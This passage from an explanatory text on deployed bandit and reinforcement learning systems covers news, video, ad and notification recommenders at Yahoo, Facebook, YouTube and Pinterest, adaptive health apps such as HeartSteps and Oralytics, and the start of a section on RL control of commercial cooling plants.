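Lyft still scores each driver-rider pair on factors such as the predicted pickup time, the length of the trip, the pay and how busy the driver is. It is unclear from that description whether the learned driver values still contribute to the score. Later requests matter at least as much under the new arrangement, since a driver who is considering one offer can't receive another. In the simulations, notifying slightly fewer drivers than looked best for the current round gave better results over time, because it kept valuable drivers free for later requests. To do this,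 the research model caps the size of each group and requires each extra driver to add a minimum benefit. People set both limits in advance.

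## Choosing news, videos, advertisements and notifications

A website choosing a headline usually has an easier problem than a ride-hailing platform, which has to look ahead because every trip leaves a driver in a different place. One headline probably has little effect on how the reader responds to the next, and the site finds out within minutes whether anyone clicked. Researchers at Yahoo therefore treated choosing news as a contextual bandit problem, using an algorithm that learns from every click. Facebook and YouTube later treated choosing notifications and videos as sequential problems, and both retrained their policies in batches.

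### News articles at Yahoo

In 2009, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page showed four articles, one with a large picture and a summary. The articles came from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) studied how to choose the highlighted article for each reader, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

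Their algorithm, LinUCB, extends the upper confidence bound to readers with different tastes. It describes each reader by a short list of numbers, x. Five of them measure how closely the reader resembles each of five groups of users, and the sixth is a constant. For every article a, the algorithm computes

score(a) = x·θ(a) + α √(xᵀA(a)⁻¹x)

and shows the article with the highest score. The first term is the predicted chance of a click, using weights θ(a) that the algorithm estimates separately for each article. The second is the bonus for uncertainty, with α setting its size. The matrix A(a) records which kinds of reader have seen the article, so the bonus is large when few of them resembled the current one. After each showing, with reward r, the algorithm updates

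A ← A + xxᵀ, b ← b + rx, θ = A⁻¹b

where A starts as the identity matrix and b starts at zero.

The formula becomes simpler if every reader belongs entirely to one group and we drop the constant. If n readers from the current reader's group have seen an article, its score is

clicks/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1)

Suppose α is 0.2, and 99 sports fans have seen an older article and 9 of them clicked. The older article scores 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. A new article scores 0 + 0.20 = 0.20, so the next sports fan sees the new one. If that reader ignores it, its score falls to 0.14, then to 0.12 after a second reader ignores it and 0.10 after a third. The algorithm then goes back to showing sports fans the older article, but it still tries the new one on other groups.

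Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on logs. Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles on a random sample of visits, and the team replayed about 36 million of those visits from one week in May 2009. At each visit, the algorithm picked an article. If its pick matched the article the visitor had seen, it received the result and learned from it. Otherwise, the team skipped the visit. Because the logged choices were random, the matching visits give a fair estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, as long as readers' behaviour stays stable.

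In the replay, a small share of visits were used for exploration, and the rest got the article with the highest estimated click rate at the time. The table shows click rates for the second group, relative to choosing articles at random.

| Rule | All the data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring reader features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, ignoring reader features | 1.594 | 1.354 |
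| ε-greedy, using reader features | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some weights shared by all articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

In the paper, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy without reader features. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since adding the same reader features to ε-greedy already gave 10.8% more clicks. Careful exploration mattered more when data were scarce, and sharing weights between articles helped too, because a click on one article then improved the estimates for others. LinUCB also lost fewer clicks while exploring, with a click rate of 1.647 on those visits, compared with 1.309 for ε-greedy with reader features.

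Every rule in the table learned during the replay, so the 12.5% does not measure the benefit of learning at run time. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they tuned the algorithms on one day's data. Some of the rules they tried took their personal adjustments from a model trained on logs from eight months earlier. These rules beat the best unpersonalised choice but performed less consistently than rules that learned readers' tastes while running.

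### Why short-lived items suit run-time learning

If Yahoo had retrained its model every night, many of the new estimates would have been for articles the editors had already removed. A run-time learner can use an article's first clicks while the article is still on the page. Yahoo also had plenty of data, since the random sample alone supplied more than 200,000 visits an hour. A bad choice usually meant only one missed click.

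Readers' interests also change while an article is live. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) confirmed this on ten days of data from the same Yahoo panel, covering 45.8 million visits. An algorithm that detected and adapted to these changes got more clicks than the standard bandits.

Recent systems that learn at run time operate under similar conditions. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a platform that runs a separate bandit for each video to choose its thumbnail. The bandits use Thompson sampling with beta distributions, as the reminder app does, and update the distributions in near real time as viewers respond. The platform chooses thumbnails after another system has ranked the videos, so that a video's rank does not distort the comparison between its thumbnails.

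*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports that a large online shop uses LinUCB, with continuous learning, to select and order the top seven recommendation modules on a page. The paper also mentions Online Matching, a bandit system at YouTube that combines offline pre-training with real-time learning.

### Sending or dropping a notification at Facebook

Notifications are harder because their effects can last. Facebook used to filter them with a score that combined supervised models' predictions of clicks and other interactions. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that the score missed effects that appeared long after the decision and didn't measure what a notification added. Someone who opens Facebook ten times a day may well click on a notification, but would probably have opened the app anyway.

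The replacement was a neural network that estimated two values for each candidate notification, Q(send) and Q(drop). The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The policy then converted the difference between the two values into a number from 0 to 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(Q(send) − Q(drop)))

For an invented occasional user, Q(send) is 2.4 and Q(drop) is 2.0, so p = 0.60. For an invented heavy user, the values are 9.1 and 9.3, so p = 0.45. The heavy user is worth more to Facebook either way, but sending the notification slightly reduces that value. With a threshold of 0.55, only the occasional user gets the notification.

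Gauci and colleagues' policy sends a notification whenever p reaches the threshold, so p is not the chance of sending, although Rawat describes it that way. Exploration comes from a separate source of randomness. An automatic controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's. This makes the comparison between the two fairer, because the new policy has to do better by choosing different notifications rather than by sending more.

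The network learned once a day from batches of tens of millions of transitions, starting from the previous day's parameters. Updating it after each decision would have made little sense because a reward could take hours or days to arrive.

In a live test, the new policy performed as well as the old system at first and better over the following days. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to daily retraining, because the first version had learned from the old system's logs, while later versions learned from the results of the new policy's own choices. This is plausible, but a policy designed for long-term value might show its benefits late even without retraining. To separate the two explanations, Facebook would have needed a third group of users who kept the first version throughout.

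### Two checks for a sequential problem

Horizon also includes a tool for checking whether a problem is sequential before anyone trains a policy. It trains a neural network on the logs to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. To see how much a feature matters, it replaces that feature with its average value and measures how much worse the predictions become.

The tool first checks whether anything in the current state helps predict the next one. If nothing does, there is no sequence to plan for, and Rawat concludes that RL adds nothing to a supervised score. The tool also tests whether the action helps predict the next state. If it doesn't, the designers need to reconsider the choice of actions.

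Next, it checks whether at least one feature both depends on the action and predicts the reward. If no feature predicts the reward, the problem reduces to a plain bandit, and estimating the average return of each action is enough. If some features predict the reward but the action has no influence on them, a contextual bandit should be enough.

In the reminder app, the weather predicts whether the user will walk, but reminders do not change the weather. Annoyance predicts walking and depends on reminders, so the app passes both checks if its designers recorded some sign of annoyance. If they didn't, the tool would find nothing worth planning for, and they might wrongly choose a bandit. Gauci and colleagues say that the checks are heuristics and won't catch every badly posed problem, though they caught many in practice.

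### Learning from old recommendations at YouTube

YouTube's system chose from millions of videos, far too many to learn a separate value for each state and action. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) instead used a policy gradient to train a neural network that gives each video a probability. The network was one of many systems that selected candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them. A recommendation earned nothing if the user didn't click it. The return for a clicked recommendation included the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

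YouTube updated the system in batches, collecting data every several hours, and new events reached training in less than a day. By then, the policy had changed, and much of the data came from other recommenders. On such off-policy data, the plain policy gradient reinforces whatever the older systems showed most.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The older policy preferred the worst items, choosing the 1-point item ten times as often as the 10-point item. Without a correction, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the older policy chose it. It then chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time and averages 5.5 points, the same average as choosing at random.

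The remedy is to multiply each update by

weight = π(a | s)/β(a | s)

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and β is the probability that the older systems chose it. If the older systems showed a video with probability 0.001 and the new policy would show it with probability 0.01, one logged success counts ten times. With this correction, the new policy in the simulation learns to choose the best item every time. YouTube had no usable propensities, because many of the older recommenders were outside the team's control and some had no randomness, so a second part of the network estimated β from the logs.

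When β is tiny, the weights can become so large that a few lucky clicks dominate training. The team capped the weights at e³, or about 20. It also corrected only for the choice of the current video, ignoring differences in what the systems would recommend afterwards. This kept the updates stable but introduced some bias, because the returns still partly reflected what the older systems showed next.

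### From one video to a whole page

A policy that picks one video should put all its probability on the best one. YouTube, however, shows many at a time. If the policy draws K videos independently and removes duplicates, a video with probability π appears on the list with probability

1 − (1 − π)^K

Chen and colleagues trained the policy to raise this probability instead of π. Taking its derivative with respect to π shows that each update needs one extra multiplier:

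λ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)

YouTube used K = 16, which gives these values:

| Probability per draw, π | Chance of appearing on the list | Multiplier, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.0005 |

Training therefore sharply raises the probability of a good video that the policy rarely chooses, and stops raising it once the video is almost certain to appear, which leaves probability for other videos. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the list and that a video's value does not depend on the others. Neither assumption holds exactly for a page of recommendations, so the formula is an approximation.

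### What the live tests at YouTube measured

The team tested the changes one after another on live users. Each successful change became part of the system used in later comparisons, so the effects can't simply be added together.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Add exploration for 5% of users and train on the results | +0.07% | not reported |
| Add the off-policy weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
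| Add the top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Reduce K from 16 to 1 | −0.66% | not reported |
| Raise the cap on the weights from e³ to e⁵ | −0.52% | not reported |

The off-policy weights almost tripled the share of nominations from outside the most frequently nominated videos, but watch time didn't change significantly until the team added the top-K multiplier. Raising the cap reduced watch time by more than half the amount the multiplier had added, which shows how easily the correction can go wrong.

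The paper presents recommendation as a sequential problem, but its tests do not show that looking ahead caused any of the gain. In every experiment, both groups used the same reward, which included the same 4 to 10 hours of later activity. Rawat points out that nobody tested a different discount factor, and that the simulations had no changing states. A fairer test of planning would have given one group a policy trained only on the immediate response to each video. The gains may come entirely from reducing the bias in old data and choosing better sets of videos.

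In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) extended YouTube's weights to cover several later choices as well as the current one. This raised the estimated reward per session on a public music-listening dataset. The policy learned entirely from fixed logs, and the estimates depend partly on a model of how listeners respond, so the benefit for real listeners remains unknown. Matveev and colleagues also observe that two recent deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use RL to match a ranking model's scores rather than to increase long-term reward.

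### Pinterest's advertisements and a marketing system that keeps learning

Pinterest reported a much larger gain in clicks from a policy that doesn't look ahead. Its ad system ranks each candidate by adding expected revenue to a weighted sum of predicted clicks, long clicks and purchases. Managers used to set the weights by hand and apply them to everyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to choose the weights for each request, along with the minimum revenue an ad must bring in. The policy chooses from only 1,000 combinations, to keep the problem manageable. Its discount factor is zero, which makes it a contextual bandit.

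Pinterest collected its training data by choosing combinations at random for at most 0.5% of requests. The reward combines the ad system's own predictions of clicks and purchases with advertisers' bids. Errors in those predictions can therefore carry over into the policy, as with the completion forecasts at DiDi.

The policy raised the click rate by 9.71% in the part of the traffic it controlled and by 1.62% across the platform. The team also tried other rewards, with very different results in the controlled traffic:

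| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user value, weighted by type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks and long clicks, weighted equally across campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

Using revenue alone as the reward barely raised revenue and lost many purchases and other conversions. The choice of reward seems to have mattered at least as much as the learning method. Yang and colleagues describe continuous training but don't say how often the policy changes. They leave learning from the policy's own choices to future work, so their system doesn't use run-time RL.

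By contrast, a marketing system from the company Aampe keeps learning while in use. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026), written by Aampe employees, reports on 11 months of its use at a delivery app. The system used Thompson sampling to choose the content, timing and channel of messages to 8.8 million inactive users, except for 10% who received the app's usual messages for comparison. Marketers kept supplying new text and images for the first four months, and for the next seven the system could use only its existing library.

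The number of days on which users opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3% in the first period and 57% in the second. The effect on sales was far smaller. Days with a purchase or similar conversion rose by 0.3% in the first period and 0.2% in the second, and the second increase may be zero because its margin of error is 0.27 points. The gains levelled off when the marketers stopped and declined towards the end, so continued learning evidently couldn't make up for old material. The trial had no group with a frozen version of the learned policy, so it doesn't show how much continued learning contributed.

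### The objection that a learner may change its users

In the earlier example, an RL system did better than a bandit by taking into account that reminders annoyed the user. The same ability raises an ethical objection, because a system that is rewarded for engagement and accounts for how its choices affect people can earn more reward by making them easier to engage.

Suppose a viewer watches a recommended documentary with probability 0.5 and a celebrity gossip video with probability 0.4. Being shown one gossip video gives the viewer a lasting taste for them and raises the second probability to 0.8. A contextual bandit that accurately estimates the viewer's current tastes recommends documentaries. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a system that looks ahead values documentaries at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0 and gossip at 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 7.6, so it recommends gossip, as it would for any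 γ above 0.25. The system receives the same reward for a view whether it discovered the viewer's taste or changed it.

A bandit can cause the same change by accident if it shows a gossip video while exploring and then responds to the viewer's new taste. But it doesn't credit the first video with the later rewards from that taste, so it isn't rewarded for causing the change.

The evidence that deployed systems do this is thin. YouTube's system met the necessary conditions, because its reward included later activity and its model let recommendations alter the user's state. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether users' tastes changed, and their experiments didn't establish that looking ahead increased watch time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier arguments that feedback from short-term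 engagement can make recommendations more alike and discourage users from returning. These are related harms, but a supervised recommender could cause them too.

A learner can also increase its reward without achieving much of what its designers wanted, and there is better evidence for this simpler problem. Aampe's system raised notification opens far more than purchases. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a bandit for choosing push messages. One proposed reward would have steered it away from the company's main goal, but the team caught the mistake in logged data before launch.

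Counting rewards over a short period limits a system's incentive to change people's tastes but doesn't remove it. YouTube counted activity for at most ten hours, so its policy would have received no reward for a change in taste that increased activity only months later. A change within a session could still increase the reward. Companies also choose between versions of a system by comparing how they affect engagement over weeks, so they may select one that changes people's tastes even if its training never rewarded that.

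Companies can also reward behaviour that predicts whether users will return, which is a better signal than clicks. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest argue that RL remains difficult to deploy, and instead add longer-term signals to existing ranking models. They found that saving images and exploring a topic in depth predicted that users would return, while a lot of light browsing often didn't. They now reward deeper activity and penalise images that users open and abandon almost at once, which improved both engagement and retention in live tests. This should discourage some kinds of clickbait. However, people who have acquired a gossip habit also return, so higher retention does not resolve the objection.

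Another option is to ask users how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a short-video recommender to take account of users' questionnaire answers. In seven-day live tests, both reported satisfaction and watch time rose. Questionnaires can reveal that people regret what they watched, which watch time can't show. But if the system has already changed someone's tastes, their answers will reflect the new tastes, and they may report being satisfied.

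Defenders of recommender systems can also argue that changing people's tastes is often good, as when a recommendation leads a listener to love jazz. The disagreement is then about which changes are acceptable, and whether to judge them by the standards the person held before the change or after it. Engagement data can't settle either question. A company could at least measure how large the changes are by giving a random group of users an unpersonalised feed for a year, then comparing what they search for on their own with what other users search for.

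## Health apps that learn when to prompt a person

The reminder app in the first section was a simplified version of what health researchers call a just-in-time adaptive intervention. These interventions use sensor readings from a phone or watch to decide when to offer help with a health goal. Designers usually write the decision rules beforehand from behavioural theory, expert opinion and old data. HeartSteps, which suggests physical activity, and Oralytics, which encourages tooth brushing, instead revise their rules as users respond.

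### Why learn during use

A rule that suited past users may not suit new ones. According to Gazi and colleagues, HeartSteps began with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then moved to adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest and adults with obesity in the Southwest. Phones and sensors also change within a few years, and so do individuals. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) report in *Personalized HeartSteps* that suggestions in the first trial had less effect on walking the longer someone had been in the study.

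Training in a simulator, as the Gran Turismo team did, isn't realistic here because nobody has an accurate simulator of a person deciding whether to brush their teeth. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the Oralytics designers had earlier data on how 32 people brushed over 28 days, but those people received no messages, so the data couldn't show how people respond to a prompt.

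Learning during use doesn't require a simulator, but a health app has very little data to learn from. Oralytics makes only 140 decisions about each person, whereas Yahoo's news panel had a huge number of visits to learn from. A bad choice can also do more harm than a missed click.

### HeartSteps

Liao and colleagues designed the algorithm for the second version of HeartSteps, a 90-day trial for adults with mildly raised blood pressure. Participants wear a Fitbit and choose five times of day. At each of these times, the app either sends an activity suggestion or sends nothing. It never sends a suggestion if the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes.

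The state includes the person's location, recent step counts, use of the app and the temperature. It also includes a "dose" that stands for the burden of recent suggestions:

X ← 0.95X + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, and X ← 0.95X if not

One suggestion still adds 0.77 to the dose a day later and 0.17 a week later. If the app sent one at every opportunity, the dose would rise towards 20.

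To predict how much a suggestion will add to the reward, the algorithm uses Bayesian linear regression. It multiplies a few features of the state, f(s), by weights β, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. The distribution starts from what the team learned in the first trial, which had 37 participants, and the algorithm updates it every night from the person's own data. The probability of sending a suggestion is then

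P(send) = P(f(s)·β > η(X)), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

The threshold η(X) is the estimated future reward lost by sending a suggestion now. Each night the algorithm recalculates it by solving a small Markov decision process in which suggestions affect the future only by raising the dose. If η were zero, the algorithm would be ordinary Thompson sampling, which doesn't account for how a suggestion affects later rewards.

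Suppose the estimated benefit of a suggestion is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With η at zero, the chance that the suggestion helps is 84%, so the app sends it with the maximum probability of 0.8. If a week of frequent suggestions has raised η to 0.15, the probability of sending it falls to 0.31.

This method is a compromise between a bandit and full RL. A bandit would send too many suggestions, for the same reason the simplified app kept reminding an annoyed user. A full RL method would have to learn how suggestions affect every part of the state from only 450 decisions per person. The dose reduces those effects to one number. In simulations that Liao and colleagues built from the first trial, their algorithm earned more reward than a Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 participants.

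People also walk for many reasons unrelated to the app, so the regression codes each decision as A − π, where A is 1 for a suggestion and 0 for silence, and π is the probability of sending a suggestion. With π = 0.3, a suggestion is coded as 0.7 and silence as −0.3, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. A poor prediction of how much someone would have walked anyway therefore doesn't bias the estimated effect of the suggestion.

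The limits on the probability keep the app exploring, in case a person's response changes. They also help an analyst later evaluate a different policy using off-policy weights like YouTube's, because a minimum probability of 0.1 keeps the weight on any suggestion from exceeding 10.

In the pilot, the algorithm was slow to cut back on suggestions when they became less effective. For one participant, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, but the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Another participant responded strongly at first. The effect began to fade around 10 July, but the probability didn't start to fall until 16 July. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm in response.

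### Oralytics

In Oralytics, each participant gets an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the app decides twice a day whether to send a prompt an hour before the person usually brushes. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each.

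The algorithm is another Bayesian linear bandit. Its state consists of the time of day (morning or evening), how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received, and whether they opened the app the day before.

Oralytics accounts for the burden of prompts in its reward instead of in a threshold. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to account for delayed effects while keeping the algorithm simple enough to run unattended on noisy data. The reward therefore combines brushing quality with an adjustment for how a prompt is likely to affect later brushing. A bandit that maximises this reward behaves roughly as if it planned ahead, provided the adjustment is about right.

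The Oralytics algorithm updates its estimates every Sunday morning, so in its timing it is a batch updater, like HeartSteps, which updates nightly. But the learning rule runs by itself throughout the trial, and no engineer trains or approves a new version between updates.

### Learning from other people's data

HeartSteps learns separately about each person, while Oralytics pools everyone's data to learn one shared set of weights. Pooling reduces noise but pulls every estimate towards the average person.

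Suppose an app like Oralytics has 50 users and prompts each of them on half of all occasions. Brushing time varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50 seconds. A prompt adds an average of 5 seconds across the 50 users, but the effect differs from person to person. It adds 8 seconds for Ana and subtracts 10 for Ben, who finds prompts irritating.

After n occasions with a prompt and n without, an estimate from one person's data has a standard error of 50√(2/n) seconds. Pooling divides the standard error by √50, but the pooled estimate converges to 5 seconds, which is 3 seconds too low for Ana and 15 too high for Ben. The typical error in the table is the square root of the squared standard error plus the squared bias.

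| Typical error in seconds | After 1 week | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, own data only | 26.7 | 8.5 |
| Ana, pooled data | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Ben, own data only | 26.7 | 8.5 |
| Ben, pooled data | 15.5 | 15.0 |

Pooling gives better estimates for Ana throughout, and even for Ben during the first three weeks, because his own data are so noisy. After that, his own data would give better estimates, but the pooled app keeps prompting him because it has correctly learned that prompts help the average person.

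Partial pooling is a compromise. The app averages the personal and pooled estimates, giving the personal one a weight of

w = τ²/(τ² + standard error²)

where τ measures how much people differ. If τ is 10 seconds, the personal estimate gets a weight of 12% after one week and 58% after ten.

Trella and colleagues chose full pooling for Oralytics after comparing it with separate learning in simulations. After the trial, they repeated the comparison in a simulator built from the trial's data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without, with no clear difference among the people who brushed worst. The team concluded that pooling had been worthwhile. It seems to have done little harm, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is tiny.

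### Did the algorithms learn anything?

An algorithm's estimates can drift in one direction by chance, which can look like learning. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this and applied it to data from 91 HeartSteps users. They fitted a model to each person's data, set the benefit of suggestions to zero in the model, and reran the algorithm 500 times. If the reruns often produced patterns as striking as the real ones, the real patterns could be due to chance.

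Of the 63 users with enough usable data, 18 had forecasts that were almost always positive or almost always negative. About a fifth of the simulated trials produced a more extreme count, so the count alone is weak evidence. But 17 of the 18 had forecasts that were almost always positive, which is more than in any simulated trial. The algorithm had apparently learned that suggestions helped many people.

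This finding supports a fixed rule almost as well as it supports learning. If suggestions nearly always help a person, an app that simply sends them will do well without learning. Learning is more useful when the best action depends on the situation, and Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence that it does. For 39 of 60 users, the forecasts consistently depended on whether the person's activity at that time of day had been more variable than usual, and no simulated trial produced a count close to 39. Location also passed the test, though only 12 users had enough data. App use, which the designers had expected to matter, did not.

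Trella and colleagues ran a similar test on Oralytics. They examined 16 situations using data from 72 participants, because an engineering fault had spoiled the other seven records. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, and that it didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, a morning with poor brushing and more frequent prompts, the estimates rose steadily in the real trial but rose similarly in simulations where prompts had no effect.

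### Did people do better than under a fixed rule?

Neither test shows that anyone walked or brushed more because the app was learning. In the HeartSteps pilot, seven of eight participants took more steps after the suggestions began, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps per half-hour window. But the pilot had no comparison group, and the new app included other features that might have encouraged walking. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes Oralytics as a one-arm trial, so everyone received the learning version. The team planned to begin a randomised second phase in spring 2025.

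*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the PEARL trial, which compared RL with a fixed rule. Researchers randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One got nudges chosen by RL, one got nudges chosen by fixed logic based on a survey at the start, one got random nudges, and one got none. The main measure, analyzed for 7,711 people, was the change in daily steps after two months. Comparing the RL group with the fixed-logic group separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of being nudged at all.

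DIAMANTE was a smaller trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 people over 24 weeks. A Thompson sampling bandit chose the type and timing of daily texts for one group, and a second group got random texts. All groups got a weekly question about mood, and the control group got only that.

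| Group | Estimated steps per day at the start | Increase over 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by RL | 3,197 | 19% |
| Chosen at random | 3,698 | 1.6% |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 3.9% |

The difference is large, but it may not come entirely from better choices. Both systems could choose to send no motivational message. The random system did so 24% of the time, compared with 9% for the RL system, so the RL group got more texts. But the random group got far more texts than the control group and did no better, which suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain the result. The trial also fell well short of its target of 276 people, and among participants recruited online, the RL group's gain was not significantly different from the others'. Random choice is also a weak baseline, and a sensible fixed rule might have done much better.

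In the REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 patients to daily texts about taking diabetes medication, chosen by a contextual bandit, or to no such texts. No group received ordinary texts. Over six months, electronic pill bottles showed that patients took an average of 74.3% of their doses with the texts and 67.7% without. Adjusting for differences between the groups roughly doubled the gap, from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), so the estimate is not very secure.

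The bandit in REINFORCE seemed to learn. It moved from negative messages towards positive ones, and the content of the texts explained more of the daily variation in adherence as the trial went on. But Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show how much personalisation added, because generic texts might have worked as well.

Prompts may also have too little effect for an algorithm to gain much by choosing when to send them. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial without RL in which tailored notifications neither increased short-term activity nor reduced sodium intake in people with high blood pressure.

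### Why a trial fixes the algorithm in advance

Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their treatment beforehand, and in Oralytics the algorithm is part of the treatment. The policy may change every week, but the team must set the procedure for changing it in advance, including the features, the starting estimates and the update schedule. If engineers improved the algorithm halfway through the trial, later participants would get a different treatment from earlier ones, and other scientists couldn't tell which version the results applied to. Regulators have a similar concern about medical software that changes after approval.

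The team therefore had to decide in advance what the system would do when something broke. Every morning, Oralytics makes a schedule of prompts that extends well beyond that day, so a phone that can't get a new schedule can follow the last one. If the system can't build a schedule, it sends each prompt with probability 0.5. It stores damaged data but leaves them out of the update. The system used all three fallbacks. Two outages of the RL service, each lasting two days, affected 23 and 24 participants.

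*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that is harder to plan for. It occurred in MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of users didn't change, so one participant got the decision meant for another. The developers fixed the problem within a day.

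### Why pooled learning complicates the statistics

Standard methods for analysing a trial assume that what happens to one participant doesn't affect the others. Pooled learning breaks this assumption. If the first participants happen to brush well after prompts, the algorithm sends more prompts to everyone who joins later, so their data also depend on that early luck. Fifty participants then provide less independent information than they would in an ordinary trial, so the true margins of error are wider than the usual formulas give.

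Another problem with Thompson sampling is that two runs of the same trial may never settle on the same policy. The simplest case is when prompts have no effect. Suppose chance makes the estimated benefit 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. The algorithm then calculates an 84% chance that prompts help, and sends them 84% of the time. In another run, the estimate might be −0.5, and it would send them 16% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, a typical estimate would be 0.05 from zero, but the standard error would also be 0.05, so the probabilities would still be 84% and 16%.

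Oralytics avoids this by using the size of the estimated benefit as well as its sign. It uses an S-shaped curve to convert the estimate into the probability of a prompt. With a standard logistic curve, the two runs would start at 62% and 38%, then move to 51% and 49% as the data grew. Gazi and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, analysts can draw valid conclusions from pooled algorithms with smooth curves like this if they allow for the dependence between participants. Methods for many other pooled algorithms, including those that use partial pooling, still need work. It is also unclear how much reward designers should give up to make a trial easier to replicate.

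### Adjusting the policy from what a user writes

People can easily explain things that sensors miss, such as "my leg is sore today". An app that can't read text may send many suggestions that the person ignores before it detects a problem. In *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, Karine and Marlin (2025) add a language model that reads the user's message and can immediately block the suggestion the RL algorithm chose, much as HeartSteps blocks suggestions when its sensors detect driving.

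Karine and Marlin tested the method only in simulation. Their simulator generated both the messages and the constraints on behaviour, so the results show that the method can use messages that accurately describe the person's situation. Real users may be vague, joke or forget to say that the leg has healed. In their 2026 survey, Gazi and colleagues found no study in which a language model reasoned about and chose from a fixed set of actions, such as prompting or staying silent, while learning from live users' responses. The health coaches and therapy chatbots built on language models that people already use hold open-ended conversations instead.

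## Cooling buildings and data centres

A cooling system has a much clearer reward than a health app, because an electricity meter measures how much energy the equipment used, while an app's developers can only guess whether its prompt caused someone to walk. The main difficulty is saving energy without letting a clinic or server room get too hot. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies tested on two working cooling plants.

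### The chiller plant and its rules

Many large buildings use water to carry heat away. Chilled water absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns to the chiller plant, where a chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water, much as a refrigerator moves heat into the kitchen. The second loop carries it to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. In cold weather, some plants can turn off the chillers' compressors and use the outside air to cool the water instead.

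A rule-based controller, called the Sequence of Operations, decides which machines to run and gives them setpoints, which are targets such as a water temperature. Simpler feedback controllers then adjust the machines to meet those targets. At one of the two sites, BCOOLER could choose these settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40–52°F (4–11°C) |
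| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100°F (4–38°C) |
| Flow in the second loop | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
| Water temperature when cooling without compressors | 42–52°F (6–11°C) |
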